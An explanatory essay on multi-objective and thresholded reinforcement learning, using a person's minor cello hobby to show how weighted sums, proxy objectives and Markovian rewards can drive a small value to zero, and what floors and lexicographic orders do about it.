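# Protecting the minor parts of a person's preferences with multi-objective and thresholded reinforcement learning

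## Values as separate components: the terms and a worked example

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act using a separate score for each thing that matters, instead of a single total. Many of its uses are in engineering. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity from the dam, water for irrigation and protection against floods, and more of one can mean less of another. The same mathematics can describe what a single person cares about. Someone may value health and income far more than playing the cello and still not want to stop playing, but an AI system that adds everything into one total can raise that total by giving up the cello. Researchers have proposed several rules that keep the values separate and could protect the minor ones. However, a system that is not allowed to let anything get worse can end up refusing most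 changes, including some that the person would have welcomed.

### From one reward to a list of rewards

In the usual reinforcement learning setup, described by Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes the current situation. Its policy, a rule that maps states to actions, picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to taking that action in the earlier state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, averaged over the possible random outcomes. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now.

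For example, an assistant might help someone plan the coming year. The state might include the person's calendar, savings and fitness. An action might be to book a checkup or accept an extra shift at work, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action given the state.

When each policy has a single score, any two policies are easy to compare, because either one scores higher or they tie. But someone must first reduce the person's values to that score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a cluster of views about how to make AI systems do what people want, including the thesis that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences. The multi-objective approach postpones or avoids reducing the person's values to one number.

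Formally it changes one thing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a multi-objective Markov decision process as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, γ is the discount factor, and μ is the probability distribution over starting states. All of this is the same as in the ordinary case. The difference is **R**, which returns a vector of d numbers (d is at least 2) where the ordinary reward function returns one. The value of a policy π is then a vector too:

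**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

Each **r** is the list of rewards from one step, E is the average over chance, and the rewards in each position of the list are summed separately. If the second position is income, the second entry of **V**(π) is the income expected under the policy, and rewards for health don't count toward it.

Here, a component is one separately scored part of what a person values (the technical literature mostly calls it an objective). A minor component carries little weight in the person's overall preferences, though they still care about it. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose representing human values as a vector with a separate entry for each value. They also point out that most work in the field handles only two to four components, while Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory of basic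 human values would require ten.

When values are vectors, one policy may score higher than another on one component and lower on a second, and the vectors alone don't determine which policy to prefer. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) say in *It's a matter of timescale* that a decision then also requires a function that turns the vector into one number and a choice of when to apply it. Turning the vector into one number by any rule is called scalarization. Linear scalarization multiplies each component's score by a positive weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1.

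### Five plans for one person

Suppose the assistant has to pick a plan for a person whose preferences have four components: health, income, friendship and playing the cello. Each is scored from 0 to 100, and a cello score of 0 means the person no longer plays. For now, the example leaves out chance, so each plan delivers exactly the scores in its row.

| | Health | Income | Friendship | Cello | Weighted total |
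|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *0.40* | *0.30* | *0.25* | *0.05* | |
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plan A | 80 | 75 | 60 | 0 | 69.5 |
| Plan B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 35 | 64.25 |
| Plan C | 55 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 52.6 |
| Plan D | 75 | 48 | 58 | 45 | 61.15 |
| Plan E | 65 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 59.25 |

For plan A, the sum is 0.40 × 80 + 0.30 × 75 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 32 + 22.5 + 15 + 0 = 69.5.

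The table gives cello a weight of 0.05 and health a weight of 0.40, so one point of cello is worth an eighth of a point of health. That only makes sense if somebody has already fixed what a point of each is. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider weighted sums a good fit when all the components are comparable quantities, such as money, but add that this is usually not the case. The components in the table look comparable only because they are all scored from 0 to 100.

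Some comparisons need no weights. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Plan B dominates plan E because it scores higher on all four. Anyone who prefers more of each component to less will rank B above E, however much they value the cello. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A scores 10 points higher on each of health and income, while B scores 35 points higher on cello. They tie on friendship. The Pareto front is the set of options that no available option dominates. E is not on it because B dominates E.

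### Where to count from, and how far down

The baseline is the state against which we measure gains and losses. In the table, it is the status quo, where the person's life scores 50 on everything. Other baselines are possible, and the choice can change what an agent does.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that lose reward for disturbing their surroundings, and compared several baselines, or reference states, for measuring the disturbance. The first baseline is the state in which the agent started. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating the dish is irreversible. The second is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. This baseline prevented the interference but introduced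 a different fault. An agent that earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The third is the state that would have come about if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Combined with a suitable measure of disturbance, this baseline avoided both faults in their tests.

The cello raises the same issue. Suppose the person's interest is fading, and without an assistant the score would drift from 50 to 40 over the year. If we measure losses from the starting state, this drift counts as a loss, and an assistant charged with preventing losses has a reason to nag the person into practising. The drift doesn't count as a loss if we compare it with what would have happened without the assistant.

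A floor is a minimum level that a component must reach. It works as a constraint on what the AI may choose, so no surplus elsewhere can make up for missing it. Floors of this sort are already in practical use, in a setting far from anyone's cello. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, work on the problem of a technology company that wants its text messages to keep more users (the "goal" outcome) without running up the cost of sending them (a "guardrail" outcome). In their method a new policy qualifies only if each guardrail outcome keeps at least a set share of its value under a status-quo policy. With t for the tolerated fall, the condition on component i is

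Vᵢ(new policy) ≥ (1 − t) × Vᵢ(baseline policy)

Allowing a 40 percent fall would put the cello's floor at 0.6 × 50 = 30. Plan B is above the floor at 35, plan E just reaches it, and plan A falls below it. Cho and colleagues ask for the condition to hold with high probability, because a company estimates these values from noisy data and can easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that a policy is safe.

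If t is zero for every component, no component may fall at all. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) imposes a rule of this kind, requiring the learned policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every component, up to a small error and with high probability. Under the closely related strict improvement rule, the AI may leave the baseline only for an option that dominates it.

When outcomes depend on chance, a floor can apply to the average or to each actual outcome, a distinction that doesn't matter for weighted sums. Suppose plan B instead leaves the cello at 70 half the time and at 0 the other half. The cello's average is still 35, and the average weighted total is still 64.25. A floor of 30 on the average accepts the plan even though the person stops playing in half of all cases, while the same floor on each outcome rejects it. Mertens and colleagues separate the two readings by the order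 of operations. Averaging the returns before applying the rule suits a company that processes thousands of videos and cares about the mean. Applying the rule to each complete outcome before averaging suits a patient who will go through a treatment once, and someone choosing how to spend a year is much more like the patient.

### May the assistant choose plan A?

Plan A has the highest total in the table, 5.25 points higher than plan B, but it ends the cello playing. Is the AI allowed to choose it?

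Some people would say yes without being confused about their own values. A person who learned the cello at school and now plays mostly from habit may gladly swap it for 30 points of health and 25 of income. If the weights are theirs and hold over the whole range from 50 down to 0, then 69.5 is the right answer, and a rule that blocks plan A harms them. Hayes and colleagues, who argue for multi-objective methods throughout, accept that someone who can state their preferences as a linear combination can use conventional single-score optimization. Their example is goods bought and sold on an open market, where prices supply the weights.

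An assistant rarely has weights of that quality. In ordinary practice, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, engineers guess at a reward function, watch what the agent does, and adjust the numbers until the result looks acceptable. The person affected may never see what was traded away, and the total score doesn't show it afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine someone asking why a robot smashed a vase. With a single score, the only answer is that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, which explains very little. With separate scores, the answer could be that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5 percent more likely. The person could then dispute that estimate or decide that the risk to the dog was worth taking. Similarly, the cellist needs to be told "no more cello" to have something to object to, because "5.25 points better than B" doesn't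 show what would be lost.

Arguably, weights can also badly misrepresent the loss of an entire component. *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, holds that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. Its main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. The essay grants that not every loss is this serious, and for most people losing the cello surely wouldn't be. But a weight of 0.05 doesn't distinguish a pastime that someone could drop without much regret from one that the rest of their week depends on.

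When there are only five plans on a single page, the assistant should ask the person to choose. Hayes and colleagues call this decision support, where the system works out a set of good policies and the user picks one. Asking gets harder when there are thousands of options, or when the choice comes in small pieces, such as a cancelled rehearsal or an extra shift, that each seem too minor to ask about. Somebody must still decide which options the person sees and what the AI may do without asking.

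The proposals for doing this fall into three families. A filter discards every plan that another plan dominates and leaves the person or a further rule to choose among the rest. An order considers the components one at a time by priority. In the thresholded version that Tercan and Prabhu study, it ignores gains above a set level in every component but the last, so once health is good enough, improving it further no longer takes priority over the cello. A floor sets a minimum for the cello, and the AI pursues the highest total only among the plans that meet it.

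## How a weighted sum sacrifices a small component

A weighted sum can end someone's cello playing even when nobody has made a mistake about the weights. Take a person with 20 free hours a week to divide between exercise and the cello. Exercise has a weight of 0.95 and the cello a weight of 0.05. Treat the 20 hours as a budget of 1, and let x be the share that goes to exercise. If every hour of an activity is worth as much as the hour before, the total is

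0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.90x

This keeps rising until x reaches 1, so the best split gives all 20 hours to exercise. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice lies at the edge of what is possible, with one component at its minimum. The exact weights hardly matter, since exercise would still take all 20 hours with weights of 0.51 for exercise and 0.49 for the cello. A weight of 0.05 therefore doesn't give the cello about 5 percent of the time, as many people would expect.

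The result changes if extra time on an activity is worth less the more of it the person already has. Suppose the value of a share is its natural logarithm, so that the total is 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln(1 − x). A little more time on either activity is then worth its weight divided by its present share. At the best split the two are equal:

0.95/x = 0.05/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.95

The cello keeps 0.05 of the budget, or one hour a week. But this depends heavily on which curve describes the falling returns:

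| Value of a share s | Best share for the cello | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| s (constant returns) | 0 | none |
| ln(1 + s) | 0 | none |
| √s | 0.0028 | about 3 minutes |
| ln s | 0.05 | 1 hour |

With ln(1 + s), returns fall too slowly to protect the cello. When exercise has all the time, a little more exercise still adds value at a rate of 0.95/2 = 0.475, while the first minutes of cello add value at a rate of only 0.05. The plain logarithm protects the cello because ln 0 is minus infinity, so no amount of exercise could make up for having no cello at all. That is a strong claim about a hobby, and it comes close to building a floor into the scoring curve.

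### Raising the cello's weight

An obvious repair is to give the cello a larger weight. In the table of plans, plan A beats plan B by 10 points on health and 10 on income, and B beats A by 35 points on the cello, which A reduces to 0. Keep the weights of 0.40 for health, 0.30 for income and 0.25 for friendship, and let w be the cello's weight. (The weights then no longer sum to 1, but rescaling them wouldn't change the ranking.) Plan B wins if

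35w > 0.40 × 10 + 0.30 × 10 = 7

so w has to be above 0.20, four times the stated weight.

If a better job offer improves plan A to 95 for health, 90 for income and 75 for friendship, still with no cello, its lead over B outside the cello grows to 0.40 × 25 + 0.30 × 25 + 0.25 × 15 = 21.25, and w has to be above 21.25/35, or about 0.61. The cello would then have to weigh one and a half times as much as health, although the person's feelings about it haven't changed. A weight that protects the cello against the current options can therefore fail when a better option appears. Scores in the table stop at 100, so a weight above about 0.93 would keep B ahead of every possible plan that ends the cello, but if gains had no upper limit, no weight could guarantee this.

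A heavy weight on the cello also distorts choices in which the cello was not at risk. Once the cello weight w passes 0.36, plan D scores higher than plan B. D offers 10 more points of cello and 5 more of health than B, but 17 fewer of income and 2 fewer of friendship, and it leaves income at 48, below the baseline of 50. After the job offer, no cello weight puts B on top while the other weights stay fixed, because the improved plan A beats B at every weight up to 0.61 and D beats B at every weight above 0.36. An assistant that relies on the weight alone will therefore either end the cello or give up too much income to keep it.

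### A balanced option that no weights select

Sometimes no choice of weights helps. Suppose the only three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two components. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w sum to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so the balanced option never wins. Yet neither of the others dominates it, and someone who wants some of each component might well prefer it. On a graph, (0.4, 0.4) lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a weighted sum never selects a point that lies below a line joining two other options.

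Other ways of combining the scores can select the balanced option. If we add the square roots of the scores, it gets 1.26 and each extreme gets 1. More generally, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that when the possible scores are bounded, every point on the Pareto front is the best point for some continuous function, not necessarily a weighted sum, that rises with every component. But some such function also ranks the extreme (1, 0) first, so an objective can reward more of every component and still give one of them up entirely.

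Rejecting the balanced option, as the weighted sum does, is sometimes correct. If the person can alternate between the extremes, a week of one and a week of the other, they average (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both components than (0.4, 0.4). But most people can't alternate weekly between two careers or two cities. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss gives the same average, but it always leaves the person with none of one component.

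### When the cello is missing from the objective

In all of these examples, the objective includes the cello. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens to components that the objective omits. In its model, a human cares about L components of the world, which the paper calls attributes, and the human's utility rises with each one. The human gives the robot a partial objective, called a proxy, that includes only some of these components, because listing everything that matters would take too much work. Each component has a lowest possible level, and a resource constraint prevents the robot from raising every component indefinitely. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

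If the robot's optimization of the proxy settles down, every component missing from the proxy provably ends at its lowest level. Suppose a missing component were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a component in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process hadn't really settled. The robot would therefore cut back the cello if it had a use for the time and money the cello takes up, even if it had no dislike of the cello.

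Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that this outcome may not be bad overall. They need two conditions to guarantee an overall loss. The first is compactness, which roughly means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than a chosen level of utility, however low. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce compactness. The second condition is that some component missing from the proxy can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing the proxy eventually takes the human's utility below the chosen level. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other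 pair of components.

A missing component and a component with a small weight are different problems, though they can have the same result. With constant returns, the person with 20 free hours gets no time for the cello in either case. With logarithmic returns, the cello gets an hour a week if its weight is 0.05 and nothing if it is missing. Anyone who inspects the objective can see and question a weight of 0.05, but they have to notice that a component is missing before they can add it.

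The philosopher Neth makes the same distinction in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A subset proxy, in his terms, leaves out some of what matters, but a proxy can also include everything and trade it off wrongly, for instance by using x + y when the true weights are unequal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover only subset proxies. Cross and colleagues study the other kind. In their example, people train a restaurant's AI to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that rise with both are highest when the AI gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, not how often training would produce them. They also point out that such an AI does at least end up on the Pareto front.

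### Losing a component without losing overall

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for overall loss. It is too weak to guarantee a loss. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy contains only happiness. In his example, an optimizer that starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, ends at about (4.25, 0), so beauty is gone but true utility has risen to 4.25. Had it started at (3, 3), true utility would have fallen from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, and the person who starts at (2, 2) comes out ahead only because beauty can't fall below 0. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and surely optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

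He proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some missing component is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that component at its minimum is worse than the current state. An optimizer that drives the component to its minimum then leaves the person worse off than before.

This condition will usually fail for a minor component. Plan A drops the cello and still scores 69.5, against 50 for the baseline. If losing the cello made life worse than it is today no matter what else improved, the cello wouldn't be a minor component. So the warnings about overall loss don't apply here. The theorem about missing components still does, and the cello can disappear even as the person's life gets better by their own overall standard.

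One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot hold every component missing from the proxy at its starting level. If the proxy ranks the remaining changes as the human would, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the human, because nothing else has changed. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot doesn't waste resources, because if it might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, the safest course would be to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. The human has the robot optimize the components with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility the human gains per unit of resource spent on a component. The human then benefits if the changes are small enough.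 The sensitivities shift as the world changes, so the human chooses again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies by having the robot trade only between the most and the least sensitive components while everything else stays fixed. Under further assumptions about the shapes of utility and cost, this leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that the human would have to measure every component and its sensitivity in every state, and somebody who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He considers a more modest strategy, in which people let the system optimize until they notice things getting worse, then stop it. This wouldn't help the cellist, who gets no signal to stop because life under plan A is improving overall. Even the combined remedy aims at the highest total utility, so it protects the cello only as far as doing so raises that total.

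### The case for adding up

Some researchers who worry about losing parts of human value still want to add the parts up. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed building a single utility function for one person out of partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich or being poor. The method would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and add them. Preferences about preferences can adjust the weights. For example, someone who seldom plays the cello but very much wants to remain a musician could end up with a higher weight on playing it.

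Armstrong expects the weighted sum to produce compromises, because a person's preferences rarely oppose each other completely. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. This is plausible because a good compromise is available and requires little sacrifice: an evening of gaming takes little away from the charity work. But in the example of the 20 free hours, every minute of cello takes a minute from exercise, and no compromise emerges unless returns fall steeply enough.

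Armstrong makes a partial exception for preferences about one's own identity, which seem more fragile. He wouldn't mind if his efforts against poverty and existential risk ended up going entirely to one of the two, but he would complain if he never read again or was never generous again. For identity preferences he suggests a smoothed minimum, which gives extra weight to whichever component is lowest. Playing the cello could be an identity preference for someone who sees being a cellist as part of who they are, but not for someone who just finds it a pleasant way to spend an evening. Armstrong adds that the person's own rate of exchange between preferences should ultimately determine how to combine them.

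If the weights are that rate of exchange, even down to a cello score of 0, and the scores are accurate, then the person would choose plan A with the same information. Forcing plan B on them would leave them 5.25 points worse off by their own standard. Wanting an extreme isn't irrational, either. In an example from Neth, true utility is x + 2y and the best possible state leaves x at its minimum. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that some behaviour that looks like a failure of optimization is optimal, and that we fear it because we know, at least implicitly, that the reward leaves out something important. Anyone who objects to plan A should therefore be able to say which premise is false.

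In this example, an error in the weights would have to be large to change the choice. With the other weights fixed, A beats B at any cello weight below 0.20, so the true weight could be almost four times the estimate of 0.05 without changing the choice. After the job offer, it could be twelve times the estimate. A small error matters more when the components are close in weight. In the budget example, changing the weights from 0.51 for exercise and 0.49 for the cello to 0.49 and 0.51 moves all 20 hours from exercise to the cello.

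The assumption of a constant exchange rate is much weaker. Suppose someone asks the person, whose cello score is now 50, how much health they would want in return for slightly less practice, and calculates a weight of 0.05 from the answer. That answer can be accurate and still reveal very little about how much the person would lose by giving up the cello altogether. Say each point between 50 and 20 is worth 0.05, but each of the last 20 points is worth 0.40, because below 20 the person can no longer keep up with their quartet. Falling from 35 to 0 then lowers the total value by 15 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.75. This is more than Plan A's advantage of 7 in health and income, so Plan B is better. A defender of sums can fairly reply that we should put this curve into the total and keep adding. But somebody would then have to know the curve's shape near 0, where the person may never have been, and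 a linear weight doesn't contain that information.

The argument also depends on the highest-scoring plan being scored accurately. If the forecast for plan A overstates its effect on health by more than about 13 points, plan B has the higher true total. An assistant that searches thousands of plans for the highest estimate will tend to pick plans whose estimates are too high. But the loss of the cello is usually easy to predict, so the person gives up something certain for gains that the assistant may have overestimated.

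How bad this gets depends on how often large errors occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) considers errors with thin tails, for which extreme values are very rare. On a bell curve, a value at least 4 standard deviations above average has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least 5 above. If true value is distributed similarly, a very high estimate most likely comes from a fairly good plan and an error that overstates its value by a fair amount, because an extremely good plan or an extremely large error is so unlikely. The person then still gets a good part of the estimated value.

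Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable systems. For an AI that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, they prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain to be safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list in case most turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is plainly false of a person's hobbies. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that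 the amount of information needed would probably remain enormous.

The paper considers catastrophes far worse than a lost hobby, but its result suggests that splitting one total into four scores won't make a very powerful optimizer safe if the scores poorly describe what the person wants. The paper also proves that an objective with little information can improve on the starting point if the AI optimizes it only weakly and stays close to a safe default. An assistant that compares a few modest changes to the coming year has far fewer chances to exploit a bad score than one that searches every life the person could lead.

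## Whether a vector says anything that a single number cannot

Keeping the cello's score separate is worthwhile only if it allows something that a well-designed total doesn't. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue for the total. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that this is false if the reward is a single number, and that building general AI this way would be dangerous even if it worked.

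### The dispute over reward

Silver and his co-authors argue that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. They consider multi-objective methods to be solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover. They also think that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might learn to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company.

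Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation. But they argue that methods for vectors are more general, because a single number is a vector with one entry. Methods for vectors therefore also handle single rewards, while the reverse doesn't hold. They add that weighted sums can't select some good options, like the balanced option in the earlier example. They also point out that no single number can represent some lexicographic orders, which rank options by the most important component and use the next one only to break ties.

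Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and how much an animal will give up for food depends on how hungry it is. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hunger is part of the animal's state, and a reward function can give a larger reward for food in hungry states while still returning one number. The example even seems to support the case for a single number, since a process with one objective produced animals with many. They answer that designers who can specify several rewards directly shouldn't wait for a system to develop them.

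Vamplew and colleagues begin their safety argument with the pebble collector, which closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligent AI that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. The danger here comes from the missing components discussed earlier, so an agent that maximized a weighted sum of pebbles and shells would be no safer. Vamplew and colleagues argue that designers will usually find it easier to cover everything that matters with several rewards than with one number. They offer this as a judgement and don't test it, though the difficulty of finding one good weight for the cello gives it some support.

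### One objective after all?

One objection to multi-objective learning is that it is just single-objective learning with a complicated objective. A system that keeps a vector still has to choose an option. Whatever rule it uses, we can define a function that gives 1 to the option it chooses and 0 to every other option, and then describe the system as maximizing that function.

The objection is correct for a fixed, finite list of options. If a rule ranks the whole list, we can number the options from the bottom of the ranking up. Suppose the rule puts plans that keep the cello at 30 or above ahead of plans that don't, and ranks by weighted total within each group. The order is then B, D, E, C, the baseline and A, so their scores are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

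A formula can even cover plans nobody has thought of yet. It takes the weighted total and subtracts 100 if the cello score is below 30. Totals run from 0 to 100, so a plan that misses this floor can never score higher than one that meets it. The result is a single number, but calculating it requires the cello score, so an assistant that has only the totals 69.5 and 64.25 can't apply the formula.

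### Lexicographic orders on a continuous scale

The objection gets into difficulty once the options no longer form a finite list. Suppose health comes first, the cello only breaks ties, and each score can be any real number from 0 to 100. Suppose also that some function u turns each pair of scores into a single number that respects this order. A short proof shows that u can't exist:

1. For each health level h, u(h, 100) is greater than u(h, 0), because health is equal and the cello decides. So there is a gap between these two numbers.
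2. Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one such fraction from the gap for each h.
3. If h′ is higher than h, then u(h′, 0) is greater than u(h, 100), because more health wins whatever happens to the cello. The gaps for different health levels therefore never overlap, and each level has a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to put all the fractions into one numbered list, but not all the real numbers from 0 to 100. There are more health levels than fractions, which contradicts step 3.

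Vamplew and colleagues rely on this standard result, but it matters less in practice than it might seem. If both scores are whole numbers, the ordinary weighted sum 101 × health + cello reproduces the order exactly, because one point of health outweighs the entire cello scale. Computers store scores with limited precision, so in principle a large enough weight always exists. An order in which the cello counts for less than any amount of health, however small, is also of little use to a cellist. A threshold on health would make the order more useful, though the same proof applies below the threshold.

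### Rewards that have no memory

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, as rewards in reinforcement learning usually do. Sums of Markovian rewards can express much less than arbitrary functions of the final scores can.

Suppose the person has two free weeks and spends each on either exercise or the cello. Each week adds 1 to the chosen component, and the person cares about whichever component ends up lower. One week of each, in either order, is then better than two weeks of the same activity. If the agent is rewarded for each week separately, the week-two reward must be higher for the cello than for exercise, so that exercise followed by cello beats exercise twice. It must also be higher for exercise than for the cello, so that cello followed by exercise beats cello twice. These requirements contradict each other, so no such reward exists unless the state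 records which activity was chosen in week one.

The same problem arises with square roots. If we add the square roots of the two components' totals, a mixed schedule scores 2 and an unmixed one scores about 1.41. If we take the square roots week by week instead, every schedule scores 2. This is why Vamplew and colleagues, in their 2024 overview of the field, stress that a nonlinear function has to apply to the accumulated returns, not to the reward at each step.

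Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare rules that rank policies using several reward components with a single Markovian reward, keeping the environment and discount factor the same. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if some weighted sum of the components already does.

The proof uses the linearity of a policy's value in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. This linearity holds for every component and for any single reward that might replace them. If the single reward's value depends on the visits only through the component values, it must be a linear function of those values. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who showed under related assumptions that a group's utility must be a linear combination of its members'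 utilities.

The result applies to four rules: lexicographic order, maximizing the lowest component, counting how many components reach a set level, and maximizing one component subject to a minimum on another. Outside trivial cases, no Markovian reward can express any of them. The last rule is trivial when every policy meets the minimum, when no policy exceeds it, or when both components rank all policies identically.

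Skalse and Abate also show that changing the shape of the reward does not remove this limitation. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories the same way, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. So no second reward can have a return equal to the logarithm or square root of the first one's return. In the example of the 20 free hours, those were the two curves that left any time for the cello. The theorem also contradicts the claim by Silver and his co-authors about risk-averse utilities, at least for Markovian rewards.

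How much these results matter depends on what we mean by expressing a task. If the task is to follow a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate point this out, but they ask for the full order of policies because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. This seems right for the cello, because if an assistant misses the ideal plan, it matters whether it ends up with plan B or plan A.

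A single reward can also work if the agent has a memory. In the two-week example, the agent only has to remember the running total of each component. The reward for a week can then be the rise in the lower of the two totals, which is 0 for the first week and 1 for a second week spent on the other activity. But this works only because the agent keeps the vector in its state, as those running totals.

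Ordinary rewards can't express some wishes about the cello. A person who has stopped playing might still want to be able to start again. Skalse and Abate study instructions of this type, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the instruction does, but no ordinary reward does so in every environment, because what remains possible depends on how the environment works. Giving the cello a separate entry in the vector doesn't solve this if that entry is itself an ordinary reward.

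### What a single reward requires of preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from the person's preferences instead of a rule for combining scores. They examine Sutton's older claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Sutton's claim is about goals, whereas *Reward is Enough* is about intelligence. A system that learns from one reward might become very intelligent, and even good at weighing several values, although the reward can't express every goal a person could have.

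Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward can express a preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. The preference is over prospects, which are probability distributions over possible histories.

| Axiom | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Pareto dominance, which doesn't rank plans A and B |
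| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred | A floor on the average |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | A lexicographic order |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories scales the preference between them but can't reverse it | Preferring cello after a week of exercise, and exercise after a week of cello |

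The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a number for every complete history, and the agent's reward at each step can then be the change in that number, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth axiom, the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

A reasonable-looking rule, such as a floor on the average cello score, can break independence. With a floor of 30, the assistant has to choose plan B over plan A. Now suppose the person has a two-thirds chance of getting plan C regardless, and the assistant chooses only what happens otherwise. The average cello score is then 33.3 with plan A and 45 with plan B, and the average total is 58.2 with A and 56.5 with B. Both choices meet the floor, so the assistant now has to choose A, which has the higher total.

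Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal. A defender of single rewards can fairly call the reversal a flaw in the rule. If plan C doesn't come up, the person loses the cello exactly as they would have without the lottery. Applying the floor to every outcome avoids the reversal, but if any chance of missing the floor is unacceptable, the rule violates continuity instead.

### Rankings with gaps

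When completeness fails, a single number can't represent the person's ranking, even with unlimited memory. If the person can't compare plans A and B, unequal scores would wrongly imply a preference, and equal scores would wrongly imply indifference.

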